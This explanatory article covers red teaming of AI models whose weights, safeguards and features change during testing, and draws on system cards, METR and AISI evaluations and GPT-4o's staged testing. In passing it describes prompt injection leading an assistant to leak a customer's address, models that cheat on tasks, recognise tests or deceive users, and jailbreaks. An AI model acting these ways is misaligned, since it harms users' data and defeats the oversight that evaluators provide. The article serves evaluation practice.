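# Red Teaming a Model That Changes During Testing: Versions, Staged Features and What Findings Still Show

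## Why testers receive unfinished models in stages

Red teaming an AI model means searching for harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities or gaps in safeguards, by hand or with automated tools. Developers do this to their own models, and several also bring in outsiders before a release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates OpenAI's use of outside red teamers to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Outside testers include individual specialists, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and independent organisations such as METR, which measures how much AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. They do much of their work on versions that the developer is still changing.

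Strictly speaking, the model is the trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of those weights at one moment. People use a system, which is the model plus its instructions, tools, filters and interface. Model-level safeguards are refusals and other safe behaviour that the developer trains into the weights. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights, such as classifiers that block a request or an answer, or staff who close an abuser's account.

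A model's weights and the product built on them can perform very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to their joint system card, the document a developer publishes at release about a model's abilities and risks. Fable has extra safeguards for the general public, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. When someone asks Fable for help with hacking, a probe that reads the model's internal activations flags the conversation and a separate classifier decides whether to block it. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, so an outsider who tested only Fable on these tasks would have learned mostly about Opus 4.8. With safeguards off, Fable's weights produced working exploits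 in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser.

This is why developers sometimes supply a variant with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic call this variant "helpful-only". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines helpful-only models as ones that answer any request, even a harmful one, and notes that OpenAI makes them by post-training, the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. METR uses the term "railfree". METR (2026) had access to both the final checkpoint and a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

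Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to three versions of one model. The helpful-only variant gives a useful answer to 95, and the version with trained refusals answers 20. With the filters switched on, 2 answers reach the user. All three numbers can be correct because each describes a different version. The first helps estimate what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a user could do after bypassing every safeguard. If the filters at launch are the ones the tester faced, the last number helps estimate what these particular requests would achieve at launch.

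### From training run to launch

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it knowledge but little polish. In post-training, they teach it over many rounds to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anthropic saves snapshots at various points and evaluates several of them along the way. An outside tester who arrives during post-training may find a model whose refusals are inconsistent or missing and whose abilities will improve in the next round.

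Filters tend to come late because a classifier needs examples of what it should catch. To build the classifiers for Fable 5.1, Anthropic collected harmful cybersecurity exchanges, altered them to resemble the attacks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added new attacks from its own automated red teamers. This work can start before the weights are final, but someone has to check the finished filter against the finished model. Product features such as tools and new interfaces follow their own schedules. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, GPT-4o's outside testers had snapshots at different stages of training and safeguarding over several months.

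Near the end, the developer picks a release candidate, the version it intends to ship unless something goes wrong. Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on this candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. After launch, anyone can test the product as a user.

Outside testers can get access at any of these points. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions of a model with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Testing can take place weeks before launch. METR (2026) made its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 47 days before the model's release on November 9. In a separate assessment, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early".

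### What each kind of access can show

Ahmad and colleagues list four types of model version that red teamers may receive. They call the list illustrative, and a single campaign can use several types.

| Version supplied | What testing it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release snapshot without safeguards | First signs of new capabilities, early enough to influence post-training | The full extent of the capabilities, because a model without post-training is harder to use; the safety of the eventual product |
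| Pre-release model with some safeguards | How well trained refusals hold; capabilities that post-training adds | The safety of the eventual product |
| Pre-release model with model-level and system-level safeguards | How well at least some of the filters hold, as well as the refusals | The effect of policy enforcement and of detecting and responding to abuse, which may not be running yet |
| Released system | The safeguards and linked tools as users actually meet them | Nothing about the product as such, but the findings arrive after users have had access |

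The top row needs care because a model can lack safeguards for two different reasons. An early snapshot has not yet been trained to refuse, and it is clumsy because its training is unfinished. A helpful-only variant has been post-trained to answer everything. A weak result on an early snapshot may only mean that the tester could not get the model to work properly. The same result on a helpful-only variant of the finished model is much better evidence that the capability is absent.

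Giving testers early access lets the developer learn the model's baseline risk while there is still time to act on it. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that early testing may also yield information nobody can use, because an update that improves the model's capabilities or adds safeguards will make the results obsolete. They add that earlier snapshots do not always give the most helpful or representative responses. Early findings can overstate the final model's risk if safeguards are added later, or understate it if the model gains new capabilities. A tester who sees only the early version cannot know which will happen.

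Access depends on more than which version a tester receives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how deeply a tester can look into a model, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has. It classifies querying a helpful-only model or a series of checkpoints as "black-box" access, because the tester sees outputs (and sometimes the written reasoning) but none of the internals. An evaluator may therefore have the right version and still be unable to find out why it behaves as it does. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, for example, METR had the final checkpoint, the railfree version and the raw reasoning. Its estimate of the length of software task that the model could complete half the time still ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored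 runs in which the model had cheated. METR treated none of its figures as a robust measurement.

### Why developers hold access back, and why testers want it early

Some of the staging is unavoidable because testers cannot test a filter before it is built. If the developer waited until everything was ready, outside testers' findings would arrive too late to use in retraining the model.

Security is another reason testers receive models in stages, because a helpful-only model is dangerous to hand over. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to carry out a cyberattack, and note that knowledge of how to get past a classifier would help attackers if it leaked. By default, OpenAI offers models that are intended to be public or production-ready. It provides helpful-only models under stricter controls when an evaluation requires them. Well-meaning testers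 can have accidents too. In its account of third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI describes hacking exercises run by Irregular, a security firm that tests its models. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a misconfigured environment let the models reach it.

Giving testers access also takes staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up the access, monitor it and answer questions while the company is trying to launch. Charnock and colleagues take these burdens seriously but think that ordinary practices from other industries can reduce them: temporary accounts that expire on their own, the least access needed for the job, and one person who handles all contact with the evaluator. They conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits do seem to justify the staff time, but it is less certain that they justify the risk of sharing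 helpful-only models, since a single leak could do a great deal of damage.

Apart from predicting how the finished product will behave, evaluators want unfinished models because some risks can arise before release. In its report on GPT-5, METR argued this about some of the threats it studies, and so it also assessed whether further incremental development could pose risks. It added that developers would ideally do such an evaluation before or during training. If the concern is what a model might do inside the company building it, an early checkpoint with few safeguards is more representative than the finished product. A test of whether teenagers can get dangerous advice from a chatbot needs the finished product instead. People arguing about whether testers got "the right model" often overlook that the answer depends on which risk is being tested.

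Staging also affects what testers may publish. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI treat its non-public models, explicitly including versions and snapshots, and their outputs as confidential. Evaluators need written approval to publish results from these models. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the version OpenAI has made generally available. The public therefore depends more on the developer's consent to learn about earlier snapshots. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and says it changed no conclusions in the GPT-5.6 Sol report because of OpenAI's review. It also concedes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

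### How long testers get

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but the test itself was shorter. Four weeks contain at most 20 working days, and writing up the results and the developer's review take up some of those.

The testing windows for Anthropic's models in 2026 have been shorter. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, through a programming interface and with the model's reasoning visible, and had the same number of days for Claude Opus 5.5. For the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* describes a limited window in March, on an early version of the model.

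In its ten days on Mythos 5.1, METR ran a small number of evaluations: an open-ended research task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and a set of conceptual arguments. METR describes these as a complement to its primary evidence, which was background knowledge about earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That may well be correct, but it rests heavily on what Anthropic chose to supply, and Anthropic could review and edit the text.

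Testers can also run out of ready-made tests that are hard enough. When METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used a minimal set of tasks, including 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. It could not, and judged that doing so through capability testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. That work is difficult to fit into two weeks.

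Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a more extreme case. AISI and Apollo Research both tested the model before release. Anthropic's system card (2026) reports that Apollo received two checkpoints within days and gave no formal assessment. According to a LessWrong commentary, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the model so often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test (evaluation awareness) that Apollo could not produce meaningful results. The commentary objects that Anthropic treated this as a procedural footnote. Another critique, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, complains that outside testers now get only days, which is not enough.

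More time would have let Apollo attempt new experiments, but it would not have guaranteed an answer, since nobody has a dependable way to hide a test from a capable model. The missing assessment is not evidence either way about whether Opus 4.6 was safe, and Apollo's name in the card does not mean the model passed. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's description of one of its own checks for deliberate underperformance, which drew 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one, and found no explicit cases. An outsider with two checkpoints and a few days could hardly make that comparison.

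Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Ten business days is half that. They observe that actual windows are often much shorter than the Code's figure, and cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI and Apollo had for less than a week.

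They argue for longer windows because testers can do more with the time. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can apply basic prompting, public benchmarks and known attacks, and will often find only the obvious weaknesses. There is usually no time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools around the model or repeat a failed run. With 20 days or more, evaluators can do these things and also draw enough repeated samples for firm statistics. The comparison assumes the same number of staff, so a longer window means more expert hours. Putting more people on a short test could presumably make up some of the difference, but probably not all, because designing and debugging a new test takes a certain number of days however many people help.

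The same authors warn that a model may change so much during the 20 business days before release that the version evaluators received is too different from the one the developer deploys. Suppose the weights become final 10 business days before launch. A tester who starts 20 business days before launch spends the first half of that time on weights that will never ship, while one who waits for the final weights has only half as long to test. Staged access is the natural compromise. Testers use the early snapshot to build and debug their tests, then run them again on the release candidate. This works only if the release candidate arrives early enough for them to run every test and read the results.

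The conflict comes from the launch date, and a developer could avoid it by freezing its release candidate for 20 business days, which would give outsiders both a long window and the right model. For about four weeks, however, the developer could not improve the product without restarting the testing period. METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 appeared ten weeks apart, so a freeze of that length would have taken up two-fifths of the interval, which gives developers an understandable reason to resist. Evaluators can fairly reply that developers choose the speed of their own release cycles, and that the public bears part of the risk when a shorter test misses something.

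## Which version a finding is about

Each finding applies to a configuration, the full set of components and settings that produced the answer. The same weights can produce different answers with a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or a new filter, so a developer that freezes its release candidate for outside testers has to keep the prompt and filters fixed as well as the weights.

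Strictly, two tests are on the same version only if their configurations are identical, and at least eight parts of a configuration can change separately.

| Part | How it can change |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training produces a new checkpoint |
| System prompt | The developer adds, removes or rewords an instruction |
| Filters | Staff retrain a classifier or move the score at which it blocks |
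| Reasoning budget and sampling settings | The model gets more or less room to reason before it answers, or picks its words more or less randomly |
| Tools | The model gains or loses web search, code execution or access to files |
| Test harness | The tester edits the program that sets the tasks, carries out the model's actions and scores the results |
| Interface | The same request arrives through an app, the developer's programming interface (API) or a cloud reseller |
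| Account permissions | The developer gives a vetted customer access that others lack |

The same version of a model can answer the same request differently each time, because a model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. Only the probability of each answer stays the same. If a version gives a harmful answer to 1 request in 20, a tester who sends 20 requests has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers. One harmful answer on Monday and none on Tuesday is therefore very weak evidence that anything changed overnight.

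The strict definition is too demanding for everyday use, since a chat app with one new button would count as a new version. A more practical definition treats two tests as being on the same version if they match in every part that could have affected the finding in question. If a test measures knowledge of chemistry through an API without tools, a search button added to the app that week makes no difference. The weakness of this definition is that someone has to judge what could have affected the result, and small changes can have surprising effects. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a commentary on faults in the programming agent Claude Code, describes one line in a system prompt that caused a 3% drop in an evaluation.

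### What a model's name tells a tester

A public name rarely identifies one configuration, and sometimes it covers more than one set of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three models under that name: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest. About a week after publishing the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI began rolling out another version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab in ChatGPT. According to iClarified's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026), that version is better at understanding images, following instructions and researching on the web. A finding about "GPT-6.2 Sol" from launch week may not hold for the version in that tab.

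A model can also be updated without getting a new name. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, for an update to two models that kept their names. If a tester writes only "GPT-6 Sol", the reader can't tell whether the finding is about the model before or after the update.

Some developers solve part of this problem by offering dated model names in their APIs. OpenAI, for example, has offered both `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The dated name refers to one snapshot, while the developer can point the undated name to a newer snapshot at any time, so the same script may test one model in July and another in October. Testers should request the dated name where there is one, and store the name that the API returns with each answer. The dated name fixes only the weights, so the developer can still change the filters or the way it serves the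 model.

Routers make it harder to tell which model a finding is about. A router is software that decides which model answers each request, so consecutive replies under one name can come from different weights. Claude Fable, for example, passes some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights were the same and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. He also points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. A report that attackers had broken Fable 5.1 would be true of the product, but a developer who retrained Fable's weights in response would be fixing the wrong model.

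### Same weights, different safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released together on November 9, 2026, are one model and two versions under this definition. Anthropic calls them "the same underlying model" in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). As with the 5.1 pair, Fable has the extra safeguards and Mythos is for vetted users. The two products therefore share their weights and differ in filters and account permissions. Anthropic similarly called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of a model in their *System Card* (2026).

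Some findings about one model also apply to another with the same weights. When Anthropic launched the original pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. It reasoned that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That is sensible for behaviour that comes from the weights, but it does not cover the conversations that Fable hands to Opus 4.8. This gap hardly matters here because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 behaved similarly.

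The inference is riskier for abilities. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands. paddo attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A tester could easily have assumed that the safeguards would not affect such tasks and treated the two versions as equivalent.

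The same issue arises in AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, where the tested and deployed versions share a product name. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it. AISI ran them with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled and warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment. The result is strong evidence that the model can find its own way into a realistic network, but no evidence that a ChatGPT subscriber could get it to do so. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes this distinction easy to follow by listing several safeguard configurations of one checkpoint and giving the dates of access.

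A tested version can also differ from the public one in its reasoning budget. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as "High" capability in cybersecurity, which triggers extra safeguards, because of its scores at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. But it deploys the model at a low setting, as it explains in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Testing with more reasoning is the right way to estimate what the weights could do, but predicting the answers an ordinary user would get requires testing at the low setting.

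### When behaviour changes under the same name

In August and early September 2025, several Claude models gave worse answers although their names stayed the same. Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure faults, which it explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The longest-lasting fault began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new feature, a context window of one million tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments a model reads, and the context window is how many it can take in at once.) At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at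 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Another fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on some of the servers that use Google's AI chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so a Thai or Chinese word might appear in the middle of an English answer. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Around the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each token, which exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips. This bug could exclude the most probable next token altogether. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The misrouting is the only fault for which Anthropic gives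 the shares of requests affected.

All of this could happen without a change to any of the eight parts in the table, so the table should include a ninth part, serving, which is the hardware, low-level software and traffic rules used to produce answers from the model's weights. Testers can seldom see this part.

Suppose a model fails a safety test on 10% of correctly routed requests and 50% of misrouted ones. (These rates are invented. Anthropic reported worse answers in general, not safety failures.) If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate is 10.3%, which few testers could tell from 10%. If 16% are misrouted, it is 16.4%. But the misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once a user had reached the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. One tester could therefore have measured a failure rate near 50% while a colleague with identical settings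 measured 10%, and both would have reported on "Sonnet 4". If they had recorded the time and platform, they could at least have worked out the reason after Anthropic published its account.

Anthropic's own checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and so still scored well on the tests. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. One remedy Anthropic promised was to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

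The product around a model can also go wrong while the API works normally. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes in March and April 2026, which affected different users at different times. Two of them were a new default for reasoning effort and the system-prompt line mentioned above. The weights and the API were unaffected, so an evaluator who tested through the API in those weeks would have missed the problems that Claude Code users were complaining about.

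### Scores that change after publication

The scores used to compare a new model with earlier ones can also change. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI takes earlier models' scores from their latest versions and warns that the values may differ slightly from those published at launch. These scores help show whether the new model is better than the one people use now, but they are less suited to tracking progress from launch to launch. A reader who takes one model's score from its own card and another's from a later card may be comparing a launch version with an updated one.

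OpenAI had also changed some of the tests. It merged the "harassment" category into "hate", so the new "hate" scores are not comparable with those in older cards. For HealthBench, which tests medical answers, it adopted an updated implementation, began adjusting scores for answer length, and recomputed the results of older models. On the version for clinicians, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 40.7 before the length adjustment and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 33.8, a gap of 6.9 points. The adjustment deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered the scores to 38.4 and 32.9. This reduced the gap by a fifth, to 5.5 points, although the answers were the same.

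A published baseline can change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. Early copies listed a hallucination rate (how often the model states falsehoods) of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By that evening the rates were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of "available model performance". Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor on the first figures, and about a fifth as often on the later ones. Anyone who cites a published score should note the date they read it.

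### Recording a finding

A usable record lets another person rebuild the test or, if that is impossible, see what they cannot rebuild. It should include every part of the configuration, the dates and times, the number of attempts and failures, and the stored transcripts. It should also distinguish what the tester observed from what the developer told them. Here is a record for an invented finding about an invented assistant, Model K.

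| Item | Entry | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | While summarising a web page, the assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in the page and emailed a customer's address to a stranger, in 9 of 60 attempts | Stored transcripts |
| Time | March 3, 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC | Tester's log |
| Name | Requested "K-preview"; every answer returned "K-preview-0227" | Tester's log |
| Weights | "Checkpoint 14, not final" | Developer's email |
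| System prompt | Tester's own, stored in full; the developer may add text before it | Tester's file; any addition is unknown |
| Filters | Input filter on, output filter off | Developer's email |
| Reasoning and sampling | High effort; temperature (randomness) 1.0 | Tester's settings |
| Tools | Web page reader and simulated email | Tester's harness |
| Harness | Version 2.3; one person checked all 60 transcripts | Tester's log |
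| Interface | Developer's own API | Tester's log |
| Account permissions | Evaluator account with a higher usage limit | Developer's email |
| Serving | Hardware and routing unknown | Developer did not disclose |

If the developer says it cannot reproduce the problem on the release version, this record gives two possible reasons. The output filter was off during the test, and the checkpoint was not final. If the tester had reported only that "Model K leaks addresses", the two sides could have argued for weeks without realizing they were discussing different systems.

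*Best Practice* (2026), from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly recommends keeping the scoring criteria and graders constant in every comparison. It advises deciding whether to hold prompts and settings constant according to the purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance covers automated evaluations and explicitly excludes red teaming. A red teamer who improvises fifty prompts in an afternoon can hardly explain each one, but software can at least store every prompt with its settings.

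AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions". Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access needed therefore depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. The requirement also affects disclosure, because evaluators cannot tell whether their access is sufficient unless they know what the developer has switched on.

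Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each method of access. They propose three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. At the lowest level, the evaluator can query the model but has minimal information about it, which might be enough for a minor update. The higher levels add access to the model's internals and more information, which can include the configuration the developer will deploy and details of its safeguards. With only the lowest level of access, a record like Model K's would probably have several more unknowns.

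### What change logs add

System cards have versions too. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) begins with a change log, a dated list of edits made after publication. Testers can use such a log to check whether the card they relied on has changed. Cards with longer histories show what kinds of edits developers make.

On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI edited it to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training the model. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The edits affect what a reader may conclude, although the model itself did not change. A test built after training is better evidence that good behaviour extends to new situations, because the developer could not have trained the model on it.

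Some corrections in Anthropic's log for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 *System Card* (2026) concern which configuration produced a result. On June 11, two days after publication, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three parts of the card. Until then, readers had been attributing Fable's results to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". The same log disclosed a change to how one set of safeguards behaved. The product had changed within two days of launch under the same name, and a tester who had examined those safeguards on June 10 would have needed the log to find out.

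A log that begins on publication day does not cover the testing window. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card as saying that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.) Outside testers would need the date of that adjustment to know whether their results came before or after it. Ideally, a developer would keep one log from the first outside access and share it with its testers, even if it published only part.

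### What outsiders still cannot verify

A tester who works through an API sees a version label, such as "Checkpoint 14", and the model's answers, but cannot inspect the weights behind them. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot verify what they are told about models. A developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if any weight did, but this would help only if the tester could also confirm that the answers came from those weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can in principle establish this without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

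Safeguards can be invisible too. A user in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted the original text of the Fable 5 card, in which Anthropic described measures that made Claude less effective at helping to build frontier language models. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these would "not be visible to the user". An outsider who got a poor answer about AI research from the public product could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had weakened the answer. The card disclosed that the measures existed, so a tester could at least have listed them as a possible explanation.

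Updates also make findings hard to replicate. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need stable access, meaning that they can keep using a model after an update has replaced it. Without that access, nobody outside the company can repeat a disputed test, and a developer could report only its best runs. Keeping old versions available costs money, and an old version with a known weakness is a security risk, so restricting this access to accredited evaluators seems a reasonable compromise.

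An honest developer may still be mistaken about what it is serving. If an outside tester had asked in mid-August 2025 which model was answering, Anthropic would have said Sonnet 4 and believed the model was working normally. The company did not open the investigation that uncovered the faults until late August.

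## Features that become available at different times

Outside testers may get a product with fewer features than the one that launches, even when the developer knows exactly which configuration it is serving. Voice, web browsing, memory and access to a user's files often become available after the model itself, and at different times. Testing without one of these features can't show what the model would do with it.

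A text-only assistant might refuse a tester's request for a customer's address. Once the developer connects it to an email account, it could write the same refusal and still send the address to a stranger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool passes a red team's test of its text but fails a test of its actions. Testers therefore have to score the agent's actions as well. PyRIT, Microsoft's software for automated attacks, can score an agent by the tools it calls instead of by what it writes.

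New kinds of input and output, such as speech or images, cause the same difficulty. A transcript of a spoken conversation does not record whose voice the model used. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI finds outside red teaming especially useful when a model gains new tools or new ways of interacting, because reliable benchmarks for them may not exist yet. They add that the interface influences what testers look at. An API suits large numbers of scripted prompts, while the consumer product leads testers to try what ordinary people do with it.

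### GPT-4o's four phases

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a good example because OpenAI published what each group of testers received. A single neural network handles text, sound and images, so the model can listen and speak without a separate transcription step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, tested successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024.

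| Phase | Testers | Model and safeguards | Inputs | Outputs | Conversation | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single turn | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple turns | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple turns | Internal tool |
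| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple turns in real time | Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app |

The four groups add up to 170, so some people may have taken part in more than one phase. The last phase came closest to the voice product, but it did not include everything from the phase before. Its testers had no image output, and the card does not list typed text among their inputs. Anyone studying harmful image output would have to use the phase-three results, which came from less finished versions.

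During testing, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI does not say in which phase this happened. If one of the ten phase-one testers had found it, the finding would have shown that the network could copy a voice from a short sample and sometimes did so unprompted. That would have been useful to know in March, when OpenAI still had months to respond.

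A phase-one finding that the model could imitate a voice would not have shown how often users of the finished product would hear an imitation. OpenAI later trained the model to keep to a set of preset voices. It also built a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and stops the output if the voice does not match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, although about 1 in 25 of its alarms in English was false. The company still describes the imitation as a weakness of the model and relies on the classifier to keep the risk to users minimal. A phase-one finding could therefore remain true of the model's weights but be of almost no use in predicting how the product behaves.

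Early refusal rates also did not predict the launch version's rates well. An early version of GPT-4o refused 83% of the requests to identify someone by voice that it should have refused, while the deployed version refused 98%. This early version may not be the phase-one checkpoint. Using its 17% failure rate as a forecast would have overstated the deployed version's 2% rate more than eightfold.

Some problems could hardly have appeared before the last phase. Phase-one testers sent one message and got one answer, so they could not pressure the model over several turns. Phases two and three allowed longer conversations, but real-time conversation is listed only for phase four. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that safeguards weakened when someone interrupted the model as it spoke, deliberately or by accident, and that poor sound quality, background noise and echoes had a similar effect. A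 phase-one tester could have played the model a noisy recording, but interrupting it requires a live connection, and the echo from a phone's speaker depends on the app and the handset. Testers could check whether all of these parts worked together only in the last phase.

Testers can reuse some existing tests when a modality is new. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech and scored transcripts of the model's spoken answers. The model gave a safe answer 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. OpenAI calls this strong transfer, which seems fair, although the share of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. The spoken prompts used a synthetic voice, and OpenAI warns that such prompts may miss intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. The 93% therefore applies to fairly clean speech, and OpenAI saw safeguards weaken under some of the conditions the test left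 out.

Adding a modality does not always raise a risk. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as marginally "medium" for text and "low" for voice, but it changed the study's method between the two, so the ratings are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI also released GPT-4o in stages, starting with text output only. METR and Apollo Research made their assessments after that first deployment, and external red teamers were still testing the API when OpenAI published the card on August 8. Holding back a feature is a sensible way to release a useful product while testing continues, as long as nobody assumes the earlier results cover the later feature. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode gained access to plugins and connected apps in September 2026, so a spoken conversation can lead to actions elsewhere. Voice mode now runs on a newer model, but even an exact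 repeat of the four phases from 2024 would miss this change, because none of them lists any tools.

### When two features create a risk together

Separate tests of two features can be accurate and still miss a risk that appears when the features are combined. For example, an assistant that can browse the web but has no access to private data may obey instructions hidden in a hostile page, but it has no private data to leak. A second assistant can read the user's private files but never sees text written by a stranger. Testers could find no risk of data theft in either assistant. If the developer then combines the two features, instructions in a stranger's web page can direct the assistant to hand over the user's files.

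ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, combined a research tool, a remote browser that can carry out tasks, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). On its help page, OpenAI warns that a malicious comment on a website could direct the agent to take information from the user's email and pass it to an attacker. It advises users to enable only the apps they need for the task.

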